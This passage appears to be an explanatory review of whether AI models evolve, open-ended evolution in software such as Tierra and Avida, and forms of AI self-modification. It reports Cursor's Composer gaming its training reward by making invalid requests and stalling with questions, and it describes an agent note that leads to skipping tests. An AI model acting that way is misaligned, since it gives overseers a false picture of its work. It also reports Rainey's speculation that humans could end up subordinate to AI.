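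Dalla Riva tested the idea on populations of very small language models. In one experiment, lineages differed in how much of the code in their training text kept its brackets. Each model's score measured how much better it predicted valid code than code with shuffled brackets. Models scored about zero when trained on code without brackets, 0.46 when 10% of the code had them, and 0.78 when all of it did. When the program chose parents by score, the average share of code with brackets rose from 47% to 89% over 25 generations. Selection had changed the training recipe, so models can evolve even when they inherit a recipe rather than a set of weights.

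In this experiment the researcher built the inheritance and the selection into the program. Dalla Riva considers his assumptions more plausible there than in commercial markets, and he doesn't claim that today's commercial models satisfy them. For example, a new programming assistant may attract many users if it has no good rivals and few if it has several, so its performance alone doesn't determine its fitness. Users also start asking for new things, and a developer may train the next version for a different purpose.

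### Whether today's models already meet the conditions

Two popular accounts conclude that families of AI models form an evolving population. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), republished from The Conversation, says that modern AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution, because people can copy and vary models and are more likely to reuse the variants that perform well. Turtel's *Darwin's LLMs* argues that large language models (LLMs) meet each condition because they have countless variants, modified models keep most of their parents' traits unless fine-tuning overwrites them, and a model's qualities affect whether developers choose to build on it.

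Open-weight families probably do form an evolving population. Related models resemble each other, variants are plentiful, and some models have far more descendants than others. Developers have good reason to start from a capable model, and its descendants usually keep most of its abilities, so some selection for ability is hard to avoid. But this argument relies on how developers can be expected to behave, and the Hugging Face study doesn't show how strong the selection is. Engineers' decisions may still explain most of how these models change, as with the aircraft that Boudry and Friederich discuss.

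Kruijssen (2026) disagrees, writing in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* that heritable variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems". He argues that models trained to reduce the same loss on the same data become more alike, which removes the differences that selection needs. In his simulations, he had to add random changes to the models deliberately. The altered group then contained the best model after about 80% of shifts in a simple prediction problem. His argument is convincing for models with a shared goal, but it doesn't fit Hugging Face, where users fine-tune the same model for many different purposes. It may apply better to leading commercial models, since competing companies try to do well on many of the same benchmarks.

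Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, raises a different objection. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems under pressure to survive. An animal has to stay alive long enough to reproduce, so evolution builds self-preservation into everything else the animal does. Developers, by contrast, keep a configuration of an AI system because it performs well on the tasks they care about.

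Drexler is right that a model doesn't need to keep itself running to leave descendants, since it can sit unused on a disk for a year and still become the parent of a new one. His description of what selection acts on is less convincing once developers have released a model, because people then choose between whole models, and a company that retires one withdraws all of it. These choices can be selection in Lewontin's sense even if none of the models does anything to survive. That doesn't settle whether such selection would produce selfish traits.

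In *Engineering and Responsibility*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to biological metaphors for systems that people engineer, because engineering gives people a different kind of responsibility than they have towards true evolution. She extends the point to AI's effects on human evolution, which she thinks our self-awareness makes more like engineering.

This is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it doesn't show that the conditions aren't met. Dog breeding is a process of selection, and people still hold breeders responsible for breeds that struggle to breathe. Bryson's warning does apply to the drift in licences. Saying that models "evolved" towards permissive licences is a fair summary of the statistics, but people chose each new licence, and some of them may have broken an agreement by doing so.

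### Viruses, crops and the need for people

Depending on people to reproduce wouldn't stop today's models from evolving, though this is another objection to the claim that they do. Many living things that evolve also depend on others to reproduce. A flu virus can't make its own proteins, so it relies on the cells it infects to build new viruses. Maize can't scatter its own seeds, because the husk holds them on the cob, and it would soon die out if farmers stopped planting it. Yet new strains of flu spread when people are immune to the old ones, and thousands of years of planting by farmers turned a wild grass with small, hard seeds into modern maize.

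Depending on others to reproduce affects who controls the process. A farmer can decide which seeds to plant, but an infected cell can't decide to copy a less harmful virus. AI models are more like maize than viruses in this respect, because people can choose a different parent model or stop making copies. Developers also have more freedom than farmers, who have to start from existing plants if they want better maize. A developer can begin with random weights and a new architecture, and the new model may then inherit very little from the old one, even if it has the same brand name.

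### Files, product lines and human–AI composites

Whether a population of AI models evolves also depends on what counts as a member. Weight files fit the idea of an evolving population best, because copying them gives nearly perfect heredity, fine-tuned versions have identifiable parents, and one file can have hundreds of offspring. The running copies of a model on a company's servers fit it less well. Their number rises with demand, but they are identical, and new models come from the stored weights rather than from any particular running copy.

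A product line, such as the series of Claude models, is a weaker case. If each version has one main successor, no version leaves more offspring than another, just as in a training run. Selection would have to act between the lines of competing companies. There are only a few leading lines, so a single business decision can outweigh any general advantage of one design over another. Dalla Riva also notes that architectures and training practices spread between companies, so a new model may inherit as much from a competitor as from its own predecessor. The textbook page *evolutionary pressures*, from AI Safety Book, likewise counts behaviours that seem useful, as well as whole models, among the things that can spread.

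Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination as a single unit. Biologists call such a change a transition in individuality, as when single cells gave rise to animals. For selection to act on human–AI composites, they would need to produce offspring that are also composites and that resemble their parents.

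Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three routes by which AI might become involved in human evolution:

- AI that doesn't reproduce could become permanent infrastructure and change which people or groups succeed.
- AI lineages that reproduce could form partnerships with humans, as separate species do in symbiosis.
- Children could inherit AI systems derived from those their parents used, so that a family passes on a person and an AI together.

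Rainey places current language models in the first group and describes such systems as having "persistence without descent", because developers keep updating them and retain the improvements. This description fits a single product line reasonably well but fits open-weight families poorly. Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 recorded descendants on several branches, although none reproduces independently of people.

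Businesses could be another kind of composite. Companies vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring. Rainey suggests that this could change if a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions became part of an AI system that people could copy. Someone could install the copy elsewhere, where it would recruit new staff and train them to work in the same way. If the new company resembled the old one and could be copied in turn, competition might favour the businesses that reproduce most successfully. Staff who followed the system's instructions would then be more likely to keep their jobs.

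Rainey also warns that humans might not be in charge of a human–AI composite. The complex cells of animals and plants come from a partnership between two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost most of their genes. He argues that humans could end up in a subordinate position like that of the mitochondria, even though they made the AI. He calls his analysis speculative, and the warning applies only if composites begin to reproduce as wholes. At present, a child may inherit a parent's old phone or share the family's AI subscription, but no rule ties the child's AI to the parents' in every generation.

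## Open-ended evolution and whether software has shown it

A population can evolve for a while and then stop producing anything new. In the genetic algorithm that shortens a delivery van's route, the routes improve until almost every copy is the best one the program can reach. After that, swapping two stops only makes a route longer, and selection removes the result. Life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years, and researchers call such evolution open-ended. Families of open-weight models are probably evolving, but that doesn't mean their evolution is open-ended.

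### Three ways to define open-endedness

Most attempts to produce open-ended evolution in software come from artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in order to study them. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016), in *Open-Ended Evolution*, report on a workshop where researchers in the field tried to agree on what the term means. They concluded that it covers several kinds of behaviour:

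- a continuing supply of new adaptations
- a continuing supply of new kinds of entity, including "major transitions" such as the one from single cells to animals
- continuing improvement in the ability to evolve
- continuing growth in the complexity of the organisms or of their interactions

They also distinguish quantitative from qualitative novelty. Quantitative novelty, such as a longer beak, falls within a range of possibilities that someone could have described beforehand, while qualitative novelty, such as the first wing, does not. Most of the artificial systems discussed at the workshop had shown only the quantitative kind.

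Mark Bedau and Norman Packard devised evolutionary activity statistics to measure the supply of new adaptations. Each component of a population, such as a gene or a species, accumulates an activity score for as long as it persists. Useless components can persist by luck, so researchers usually compare the scores with those from a "shadow" population in which selection is random. Evolution counts as unbounded if new adaptive components keep appearing and the total scores keep growing. The fossil record passes this test. No finite run can prove that growth will never stop, so researchers look at which curve fits the data best. In a long-running laboratory experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, for example, the best fit for the rise in fitness is a power law, which has no upper limit.

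Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, drop the requirement that anything evolves. They define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, which they call artifacts, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

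- Novelty: for every t and every T after t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

In other words, something harder to predict always lies further ahead, but seeing more of the series always makes it easier to predict. A television showing random static fails on novelty, because a viewer who has learned the statistics of static has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, it fails on learnability, because earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. Open-endedness also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them, or for an alien who already knows everything about flight.

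### Cases on which the definitions disagree

Suppose that selection favours longer strings of 0s and 1s, and the strings grow by one digit every generation. Each extra digit is a new adaptation, so this trivial system meets the simplest definition. Alastair Channon, who raised the problem at the workshop, therefore also requires a sustained rise in accumulated adaptive success. The system fails the observer-based definition if the observer is interested in length, because anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict every later length.

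Random drift gives the opposite result. Suppose a trait has no effect on fitness and its average goes up or down by 1 at random each generation. After t generations, the best forecast of the average at generation T is its current value, and the expected squared error is T − t. The error grows with the distance of the forecast and shrinks with each generation observed, so the trait is both novel and learnable for someone who cares about it. But nothing has adapted, and the activity statistics use a shadow population to discount changes like this.

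The definitions can also classify the same real system differently. Channon's Geb is a simulated world in which agents evolved behaviours such as following, fighting, fleeing and mimicking. It was the first artificial system to be classified as unbounded using activity statistics. Yet Channon found that the evolving behaviours became harder to see over time. If people can no longer work out what is new, Geb isn't learnable for them and so isn't open-ended by the observer-based definition.

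Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as open-ended within its narrow domain. During training it kept producing strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. But training improved a single player, rather than a population, through games against itself, so a system can be open-ended in this sense without evolving.

### Parasites in Tierra

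The best-known early attempt to produce open-ended evolution in software is Tierra, by the biologist Thomas Ray. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray describes starting with one hand-written program of 80 instructions whose only function was to copy itself, running in a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. He set no goal for the programs. They took turns using the processor, and once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. The programs varied because their code changed at random, both in memory and during copying.

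Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. The original program marked its end with the pattern 1110 and the start of its copying routine with 1100. A single mutation could turn 1100 into 1110, so that the program calculated its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. It then copied only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring had no copying routine. But programs in Tierra could run each other's code, though not overwrite it, and the short programs reproduced by running the copying routine of a nearby host. When hosts became scarce, the parasites couldn't find a routine to use and died off, and the hosts recovered.

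The programs also evolved other strategies that Ray hadn't designed. Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite got around the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" took over the processor time of parasites that tried to use them, and drove the parasites to extinction. Later, 61-instruction programs appeared that could reproduce only next to similar programs, followed by 27-instruction cheats that exploited this cooperation.

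Parasites also helped to preserve variety. Ray turned off mutation and started a run with hosts of 20 different sizes. Only 8 sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he added a parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite's, remained after 35 million instructions.

Ray described all this as open-ended evolution, and his longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, gave some support for that. Programs about 80 instructions long dominated for at least 178 million executed instructions, and then programs 400 to 800 long replaced them within 1 or 2 million. But Taylor and colleagues report that every run eventually reached a state in which the only new variants were neutral ones, which selection neither favours nor opposes. Activity statistics also showed that diversity in Evita, a similar system, was bounded, unlike diversity in the fossil record. Tierra is good evidence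 that software can evolve strategies nobody planned, but its runs eventually stopped producing new ones.

### How Avida evolved a complex function

Avida, a later system of self-copying programs, adds rewards for solving problems. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how evolution produces features too complex to appear in one step. Each population had 3,600 programs, descended from a hand-written program of 50 instructions that could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. Programs that performed any of nine logic functions on two binary numbers ran faster and so reproduced sooner. The simplest functions doubled a program's speed, while the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32.

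EQU outputs a 1 wherever its two inputs have the same digit and a 0 elsewhere, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 elsewhere. Building EQU takes at least five NANDs.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the simpler functions also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU did. This was despite more variants arising on average in the populations rewarded only for EQU, about 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million. No particular simpler function was essential. When the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of them at a time, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations.

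Because Avida records every ancestor, the researchers could trace one successful lineage in full. EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only steps where an offspring differed from its parent. Forty-five of those steps raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU disabled a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, but EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that step. The first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of the 35 also served simpler functions.

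The experiment shows how selection can build complexity, but people had chosen the nine rewarded functions in advance. The rewards multiply, so a program that performs all nine runs 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) times as fast, and performing more logic functions earns no further reward. The traced lineage reached that point by step 306. Taylor and colleagues mention early results in which fitness in Avida's default environment kept rising without approaching a limit. This is a weaker result than open-endedness in the sense of new kinds of adaptation, because fitness can rise when programs merely copy themselves a little more efficiently.

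### Self-copying programs from random code

In Tierra and Avida, a person wrote the first self-copying program. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a program could arise without anyone writing it. The researchers filled a pool with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language with only ten instructions. In each round, or epoch, their software picked programs in pairs, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it again. Some instructions copy a byte from one place to another, so running a pair could change both programs. They set no goal and gave no rewards.

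In many runs, a program eventually appeared that copied itself over its partner, and its copies soon filled the pool. The researchers detected these takeovers mainly by measuring how well the pool's contents compressed, since many copies of one program compress far better than noise. They compared four kinds of run, 1,000 of each.

| Starting programs | Random mutation | Length in epochs | Runs with a takeover |
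|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.024% | 16,000 | About 40% |
| Random, with the pairings fixed in advance | None | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random | 0.024% | 128 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Random, plus one hand-written self-copier | 0.024% | 128 | 22% |

The last row shows that 128 epochs are often enough for an existing self-copier to take over. Takeovers were rare in the short random runs, so few of the pools can have started with a working self-copier. Self-copiers also arose without mutation. The researchers conclude that most arose because programs rewrote one another.

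Other languages give different results. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had earlier found self-copying Lisp programs by random search. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no self-copiers emerge even after billions of executions, although hand-written ones spread when added. The shortest they could write was 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language, and they suspect this is too long to arise easily by chance.

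Some evolution continued after the takeovers. In a simulation of the Z80, a real processor, several self-copiers that used one method of writing to memory often coexisted until others with a more robust method replaced them. The researchers call their evidence for growing complexity anecdotal and leave open how much complexity such systems can reach. Their experiment shows that evolution can start without a designed ancestor, but whether it continues indefinitely is a separate question.

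### Why digital worlds level off

Artificial worlds often run out of problems to solve. In POET, a system in which simulated agents evolve alongside the terrain they cross, Hughes and colleagues expect progress to stop once the agents can cross every terrain the software can describe. AdA, an agent trained on games in a simulated three-dimensional world, had 25 billion possible tasks, but its new abilities began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits on the variety of tasks and the size of AdA's neural network.

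A second difficulty is that simple organisms may gain nothing from becoming more complex. If a program survives by copying itself, extra abilities are a burden unless they help it copy or get more resources. In one of the random-code experiments, very short self-copiers hardly changed once they appeared. Similarly, in simulations of protocells, which are very simple artificial cells, Steen Rasmussen found that his design evolved only towards a better metabolic rate. He thinks protocells need a richer environment to do more, but warns that adding complexity at random tends to produce a useless mess.

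The rules of the world can also limit evolution. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the programs in the random-code experiments run on a fixed interpreter, so they can change without changing what each instruction means. It contrasts this with the early work of Nils Barricelli, whose "norms" defined the rules of interaction themselves. Space is another limit, especially on major transitions, which make larger individuals out of smaller ones. A world of fixed size has room for fewer individuals after each transition, and David Ackley argues that it would eventually contain a single individual that lives forever.

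Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Coevolution.** In Geb, agents face selection from one another instead of a fixed test, so their problems change as they evolve. POET changes the terrain and also moves agents between terrains, which produced solutions that direct training could not find.
- **Rewarding novelty.** Novelty search selects whatever behaves differently from what came before. It does keep producing new behaviour, but only within what the system can represent, and someone has to decide how to measure the difference between two behaviours.
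- **Scaling up.** Ackley proposes designing worlds in which more memory or a larger population always raises the ceiling. With AdA, a larger agent and more tasks both led to success in a wider range of environments.
- **Language models.** Hughes and colleagues suggest using these models to propose changes and to judge which results people would find interesting. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, both from 2025, use language models to rewrite programs.

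Language models may be the most promising of these for producing useful inventions, because they can propose sensible changes to a program, while most random changes break it. They also make it harder to tell where the novelty came from, since they learned from human writing. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues considered extending the evolution of code beyond specific domains to be an open problem.

### Four kinds of deployed software

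Software products in everyday use change constantly and often surprise people, so they can look more open-ended than Tierra. One way to find out where the novelty comes from is to ask whether anything new would still appear if people stopped contributing.

A chatbot with fixed weights doesn't meet the evolutionary definitions of open-endedness, because its running copies are identical and don't evolve. Hughes and colleagues argue that it doesn't meet their own definition either. If a model could learn the patterns in a fixed set of training data, an observer could eventually learn them too, and the model's answers would stop being new. Their argument applies only to an observer who could model all that data, which no person could. To someone with a limited memory, a chatbot might seem open-ended for years, as reading Wikipedia in a well-chosen order might.

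Hughes and colleagues also concede that a model's context, the text it is currently working with, could offer a way around their argument. A model could combine ideas there, test them against an outside check and build on the ones that pass. An ordinary chatbot doesn't do this for long, because most of what it works out is lost when the conversation ends. Much of the variety in its answers comes from people's questions and documents, and it would produce nothing without users.

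**A recommender retrained on its users' clicks**, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed, keeps changing, but like a single training run, it doesn't evolve if each version simply replaces the last. It is less clear whether the recommender is open-ended by the observer-based definition. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a model retrained on its own interactions with people no longer has a fixed source of data. But a recommender only chooses among the videos people upload, so if they stopped uploading, it could only reorder the same collection.

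The videos are a better candidate for an evolving population, since creators copy popular formats and vary them, and the recommender affects which ones they see succeed. Takashi Ikegami similarly considered the tags on a photo-sharing site an example of open-ended evolution. Over three years, the number of tags grew, and existing tags prompted users to invent new combinations and upload new photos. Taylor and colleagues call the users' role a complicating factor, because people supplied both the tags and the photos.

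An **open-source code base**, a program whose code anyone may copy and modify, comes closer to meeting the definitions. Its versions inherit almost everything from earlier ones, rival copies can develop separately, and a useful component can make new kinds of program possible. Bedau found a comparable pattern in patents, where one invention allows a new kind of technology to appear and diversify. He calls this "door-opening" evolution. Programmers can also read the changes, so the results are learnable. It is disputed whether code bases meet the requirement that selection explain the adaptations, because programmers usually write a feature knowing what it is for.

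Most of the novelty in such a code base has come from its programmers. Coding agents now contribute some of it, and an agent could keep making changes after the programmers left. It would need a way to tell useful changes from useless ones. Automatic tests can help with this, but someone has to write tests for abilities the program doesn't have yet, or an agent has to think up those abilities and judge whether they are worth having.

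**The model market as a whole** has the best claim of the four to being open-ended. Open-weight families contain heritable variation, and companies keep releasing models with abilities that earlier ones lacked. People find these abilities hard to predict but can learn from each release, so the market has probably been open-ended so far for human observers. Hughes and colleagues allow for this limit by calling a system open-ended up to some time horizon. The market is still too young to show whether it will level off.

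The evidence for open-ended evolution is weaker. Researchers could test for it by applying activity statistics to the family trees of models on Hugging Face. They would count how long each inherited feature persists and compare the result with a shadow population in which people chose parent models at random. Without such a test, a stream of better models could result from engineers' ideas, more computing power and new data as easily as from selection among models. If people stopped contributing, automatic fine-tuning software could keep producing variants, but it would mostly repeat recipes that people had written. New architectures and training methods still come largely from researchers, with increasing help from the models.

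## What counts as self-modification

Software could keep changing after people stopped working on it by modifying itself. Self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to what determines its own later behaviour. It differs from evolution, since a single program could rewrite itself for years without leaving offspring, and the model families on Hugging Face change from one generation to the next even though no weight file edits itself. Claims that an AI "rewrites itself" or "learns from every conversation" can refer to different processes, some of which aren't self-modification.

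### Four questions to ask about a change

1. What changes? It could be text that the model reads, the code around the model, its weights, or the procedure that sets the weights.
2. How long does the change last?
3. Who starts it?
4. Who judges whether to keep it?

A change that disappears at the end of a conversation doesn't count as self-modification because it isn't lasting, and neither does one that an engineer plans and carries out, because it isn't the system's own. The answer to the fourth question doesn't affect what counts, but it matters for control. For example, an agent that rewrites its own instructions might need an engineer's approval for each new version, or it might start using the new version straight away.

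The answers also depend on what counts as the system. Writing a note for later use changes the agent, which consists of the model, the scaffold and the notes, but it doesn't change the model, because the weights stay the same.

### Five levels, from a conversation to a new way of learning

The cases in the table range from an ordinary chat to research systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine consists of coding agents that rewrite their own code. SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a language model write its own training data. The success-story algorithm, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets a learner change how it learns.

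| Level | Real case | What changes | How long it lasts | Who starts it | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adapting within a conversation | A chatbot picks up a user's name | The text the model is working with | Until the conversation ends | The user | Nobody, unless the user objects |
| 2. Writing notes or skills | ChatGPT's memory feature | Stored text that later conversations use | Until someone deletes it | The user or the system | The user, who can delete it |
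| 3. Editing prompts or scaffold | Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | As long as the new version or its descendants remain in use | The agent, within a search that researchers set up | Test results |
| 4. Changing weights | SEAL | The model's weights | For one task or permanently | The model, when researchers give it new material | Questions with known answers |
| 5. Changing the learning procedure or building a successor | Success-story algorithm | The way the learner modifies itself | Until the algorithm undoes it | The learner | Measured reward |

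Level 1 is not self-modification because none of its changes last. The other four levels can qualify, although people set the limits in every case. In the success-story algorithm, for example, the learner decides when to run a check that undoes any changes that have not increased the long-run rate of reward. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) reports that such learners solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe. Level 5 also includes building a successor, which AI models already help engineers do.

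### Memory and skills in everyday products

Most self-modification in deployed products is at level 2. ChatGPT's memory feature can store a detail from one conversation, such as that the user is vegetarian, and supply it as text in later ones. The user can view and delete the stored details. Coding agents keep notes in files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file of project notes at the start of a session and can add to it.

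Agents can save procedures as well as facts. An agent that has worked out how to do a task, such as filling in a company's expense form, can save the steps as a skill, which is a file of instructions, sometimes with code. The scaffold loads the file when the task comes up again.

Notes can also preserve mistakes. If an agent's tests fail because of a brief network fault, the agent might write that the tests are broken. In later sessions, it would read the note and skip the tests until someone corrected the note.

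### The Gödel machine, which must prove that a change is good

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who studied mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine's goal is to maximise its expected reward over the rest of its life:

u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

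Here r is the reward at each step, T is the last step, and E is the average over what might happen. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also has a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings, and the rewards and costs of its actions. It then works as follows:

1. The problem solver deals with the outside world as best it can.
2. Meanwhile, the proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making it now gives a higher u than leaving the program as it is.
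3. When it finds such a pair, the program carries out the rewrite and continues with its new code.

If the machine leaves its program as it is, it can keep searching for a better rewrite. A proof therefore shows that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to search, and not only better than the present code. The machine can even replace its goal, but only if it proves that the new goal is better according to the old one. This prevents it from switching to a goal just because that goal would give it huge rewards.

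Some proofs might be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, where the time saved over a long life clearly outweighs the time the change takes. But Gödel showed that any set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic is either flawed or leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore some improvements that would help, as well as any whose proofs it can't find in the time and memory it has.

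The design has remained theoretical partly because the search can take so long. The initial searcher tries short proof-writing programs first and divides its time among them according to each one's preset probability, P. If the right program needs f steps, the search takes at most a fixed multiple of f/P steps. Suppose the language has ten instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, so that P is 1/10²⁰. Then f/P is at least 10²⁰ steps, which take more than 3,000 years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber leaves open which useful theorems a practical machine should start with so that it doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

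Writing the axioms would be at least as hard. Schmidhuber points out that they can include probabilities, so the machine doesn't need certainty about the world. But to prove that a change to a chatbot's weights will give better answers, the machine would need axioms that formally describe what people ask and which answers help them. Nobody has such a description, and a proof from wrong axioms could justify a harmful change. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from the Gödel machine, but it tests its rewrites instead of proving that they help.

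### SEAL, a model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare their method, SEAL, to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. In one experiment, the model reads a short passage and writes a "self-edit", which here is a list of the passage's implications. A standard procedure then fine-tunes the model on this list, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

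An outer loop trains the model, Qwen2.5-7B (about 7 billion weights), to write better self-edits. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The researchers tried every self-edit on a copy of the model, kept the one that led to the best answers for each passage, and fine-tuned the model to write more like those. The final test used 200 new passages and 974 questions.

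| What the model trained on | Correct after training on one passage | Correct after training on all 200 together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Its own implications, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

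The model gained more from training on its own rewrite of the passage than from training on the raw text, which barely helped. In the one-passage test, SEAL beat the much larger GPT-4.1 by about seven answers out of 974, which is too few to mean much.

The second experiment used visual puzzles from a benchmark called ARC. A model with 1 billion weights chose how to vary the example puzzles, for instance by rotating them, and how fast and how long to train on them. Its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before the outer loop. But the test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings. With settings designed by people, the model solved all of them.

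When researchers used SEAL to update a model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. Its performance didn't collapse completely, and nothing in the training rewarded it for remembering. Testing a single self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds because each test meant fine-tuning and running a whole model.

People still choose the passages, write the questions and set the rule that turns a self-edit into new weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, but that SEAL restricts it to training data and settings.

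A more direct method appeared in November 2026, when Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its own graded answers. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that the model compared mathematics answers it had finished with answers that had hit the length limit. It found an internal pattern that distinguished the two groups, then weakened that pattern. Accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems, or about 32 more correct answers. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a commentary with the same title as the paper, thinks people may come to see the work as a turning point. That seems premature, because the result covers one kind of problem and the edit may mostly have helped the model finish its answers.

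### Why released models keep their weights fixed

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did well doesn't change its weights. Continual learning is the ability to add knowledge without losing existing knowledge, and forgetting is the main obstacle. Erden and Faltings trace forgetting to the training procedure, which lowers the loss on the new task alone, without protecting what the network learned before.

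The single-weight network described earlier shows this forgetting. Its loss was (w − 3)², so training moved w to 3. Training it next on a second task with loss (w + 1)² moves w to −1 and raises the loss on the first task from 0 to 16. Training on both tasks together would settle at w = 1, with a loss of 4 on each. A large network can often do well on two tasks when trained on both together, so the forgetting isn't simply due to a lack of capacity.

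IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three kinds of remedy for forgetting. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, limit changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or add new parts to the network. Google's prototype, Hope, instead has parts that update at different speeds, so that some adapt quickly while others hardly change. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI at IBM, says that Google's results don't solve forgetting.

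Goodhart also gives a commercial reason to keep weights fixed. Customers expect a model that worked yesterday to work today. A model that kept learning could behave differently for different users and would be harder for a company to check for safety.

Some researchers expect this to change soon. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer, predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. By late November 2026, however, no leading laboratory appears to have reported a released model that updates its own weights as people use it. In a March 2026 paper, covered in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik describe how engineers have to retrain released models when conditions change.

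### Products retrained every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains some of its models so often that they can seem to learn by themselves. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes the model behind Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor uses people's reactions to its suggestions to train the model.

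In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by suggesting something only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Jain reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

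*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. The company collects billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, from people's use of the current version. It turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the result. If it finds no serious decline, it releases the new version, as often as every five hours. When versions were compared among users, the new agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

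These changes to Composer's weights are lasting, but Cursor starts the training and decides which versions to release. The retraining is quick, but it isn't self-modification because people control it. Cursor can also start again from an earlier point. For example, it built Composer 2.5 on the same open model as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Composer's behaviour did influence its own training, though. Cursor originally threw away examples in which Composer made an invalid request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Staff noticed that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward.

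In both cases, people corrected the standard used to judge the model during training. A system that judged its own changes might keep using a faulty standard. In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection on actual results can eventually correct a population that has adapted to the wrong target, but this may be slow.

### Whether only changes to weights count

Transformer describes learning as essentially a change to a model's weights. On that view, an agent that writes notes hasn't modified itself, because its weights stay the same.

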